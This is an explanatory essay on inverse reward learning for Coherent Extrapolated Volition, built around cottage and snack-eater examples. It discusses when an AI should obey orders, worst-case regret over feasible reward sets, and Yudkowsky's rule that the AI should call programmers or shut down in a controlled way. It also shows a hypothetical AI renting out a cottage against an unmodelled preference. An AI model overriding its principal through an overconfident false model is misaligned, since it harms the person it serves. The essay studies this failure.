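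Adding irrelevant features had a milder effect. The machine obeyed more often than it needed to, but still did better than if it had always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a machine too many features rather than too few. A richer model makes it harder to single out one utility function, but here the resulting uncertainty makes the machine more likely to obey.

They also suggest a way to detect missing features. Almost any single order is the best one under some set of weights, so a machine that fits the weights to one order should nearly always agree with it. The machine obeys its first ten orders regardless and checks how often it would have agreed. If it would often have disagreed, its model probably lacks something, and it should keep obeying. In the simulations, this check helped when features were missing and did no lasting harm when they weren't. It would still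 miss some false models, such as the one that leaves out the snack-eater's impatience, because that model fits his afternoon choices perfectly.

### Reasoning over every feasible reward function

IRL methods usually pick one reward function that fits the evidence and act as if it were true. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose keeping the *feasible set*, which contains every reward function the evidence allows, and choosing the plan with the smallest worst-case loss over that set. They assume only that the true reward function is in the set, so they use no probabilities.

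The AI can use that smallest worst-case loss to judge whether it knows enough to act. Lazzati and Metelli call this loss the "uninformativeness" of the evidence for a given purpose. In the cottage example, if the AI cannot ask, renting gives the smallest worst-case loss, which is 6. If that loss is too high, the AI needs more evidence or has to accept a weaker guarantee.

An AI can guarantee low regret without having learned what someone wants. Renting the cottage out limits the man's loss to 6, but the AI still doesn't know whether he treasures it. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) points out that a limit on regret for one set of options generally doesn't hold for another. New options would keep arising in CEV, so an AI would have to recalculate the limit for each new set.

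The feasible set is easy to define for someone who always chooses perfectly, because the AI can discard every reward function that makes any of her choices a mistake. It cannot do this for people who make mistakes. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) gives these reward functions less weight instead of discarding them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) sets a limit on how much each person loses through mistakes, and keeps every reward function under which each person's loss stays within it.

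For example, a snack is worth 6 to the snack-eater and the benefit to his health is worth 10, but he takes the snack 73% of the time, so he loses an average of 2.9 units a day. Suppose an AI knows the value of the snack and assumes that he loses at most 3 units a day. It can then conclude that the health benefit is worth between −5.2 and 10.1 to him, a wide range that includes the true value of 10. If the AI instead assumes that he loses at most 1 unit a day, the range shrinks to between 2.3 and 7.4, which excludes the true value.

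With the wider range, the plan with the smallest worst-case regret is to take the snack 73% of the time, as he does. Copying him loses at most 3 units, while any other mixture could lose more. Lazzati and Metelli note that many methods for imitating people can be understood as applying their worst-case rule.

To improve on his choices, the AI needs evidence from occasions when he makes different mistakes. When both rewards are a month away, he picks the snack only 12% of the time. If the AI assumes that these choices lose at most 0.5 units on average, they imply that health is worth at least 5.4. Combining the two ranges puts the value of health between 5.4 and 10.1, so the AI can now choose health every time and lose at most about 0.6 units a day. But this depends on the normative assumption that he chooses better when he plans ahead.

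Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues combine evidence from different people in the same way. They simulated travellers on a grid of 400 squares with 20 portals, each of which moved a traveller to another square. Each traveller knew how to use only one. They measured how far the best possible route fell short of optimal according to the inferred rewards, where 0 is a perfect result. As the number of travellers rose from 1 to 20, this error fell from 0.39 to 0.04. With maximum-entropy IRL, the error hardly changed, from 0.56 to 0.55, because that method gives high rewards to whatever travellers do most often, and most of them ignored most of the portals.

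The result is encouraging for CEV because it suggests that an AI could learn what good choices look like from people who each make many bad ones. But it depends on every traveller wanting the same thing and on the limits not excluding the true rewards. The researchers acknowledge that the limits may be unknown in practice, and suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance. Checking performance is harder for CEV, because nobody has the right answers to compare against.

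The feasible set also always includes the reward function that scores everything equally. To avoid choosing it, the researchers pick the reward function that most favours people's behaviour over a baseline they assume is much worse, such as acting at random. So their method uses the whole set to narrow the possibilities but still ends with a single reward function.

### CEV's rule not to guess

In Yudkowsky's proposal, when spread and muddle grow too large, the young AI should leave the question open rather than guess, and should call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way. If humanity's volition as a whole was too chaotic, he wanted the attempt to "fail visibly and safely".

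Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to be "conservative about saying 'yes'" and to listen carefully for "no". Maximising expected value has a similar effect when acting could do far more harm than waiting. The AI needs to be over 97% sure that the man doesn't care about the cottage before selling beats renting. Yudkowsky's rule in effect assumes that most large decisions are like this one. That is reasonable for changes nobody can undo, but waiting to release a cure for a fatal disease also does harm that nobody can undo.

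The programmers would have a similar power to refuse. Yudkowsky thought they should be free to switch the AI off before its final launch, but not to steer it towards results they liked. He also considered appointing a "Last Judge" to look at the predicted outcome and approve or reject it. A judge could reject an outcome for reasons missing from all the AI's models. However, Yudkowsky expected even a good future to contain things that would horrify people today, as the America of 2000 would have horrified many Americans in 1800. A judge might therefore reject the right outcome.

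None of this helps if a false model makes the AI too confident. In the cottage example, the AI is so confident after eight weekends that it has no reason to call anyone.

### When the true model is missing, or nothing is ruled out

Suppose the AI has not considered a third model, in which the man could bear to sell the cottage but not to have strangers living among his parents' things. Renting it out would then have a value of −300 to him. An AI that compares worst values would still rent it out, because it believes that renting is worth 4 whichever model is right. An AI that maximises expected value may do the same if it cannot ask him. If it asks only whether he cares about the cottage, he will say yes and it will rent the cottage out. It would do better to ask whether it may rent the cottage out, because he can refuse without the AI knowing why. This works for plans he can understand,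 but many of the plans that CEV might consider would be too hard for anyone alive today to understand.

The AI could protect itself by considering more models, but if it considers too many, the rules no longer help it choose a plan. In the extreme case, every reward function with scores between −1 and 1 remains possible. If the AI gives each reward function the same probability as its exact opposite, every plan has an expected value of 0. Every plan, including doing nothing, also has a worst-case value of −1, because some reward function gives it that score.

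The AI can still choose by minimising worst-case regret. With two options, choosing either one could lose 2 units, while tossing a coin between them could lose at most 1 on average. This matches Armstrong and Mindermann's bound of half the worst possible regret. With ten options, choosing at random could lose up to 1.8 on average. But the AI's choice doesn't depend on anything it has observed about the person, and asking the person doesn't help, because every answer is compatible with every reward function.

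An AI has to rule out some models of a person before any of these rules becomes useful. If it had even a rough upper limit on how much people lose through their own mistakes, it could copy their choices and keep their losses within that limit. To do better than copying, it would need to know when they choose well.
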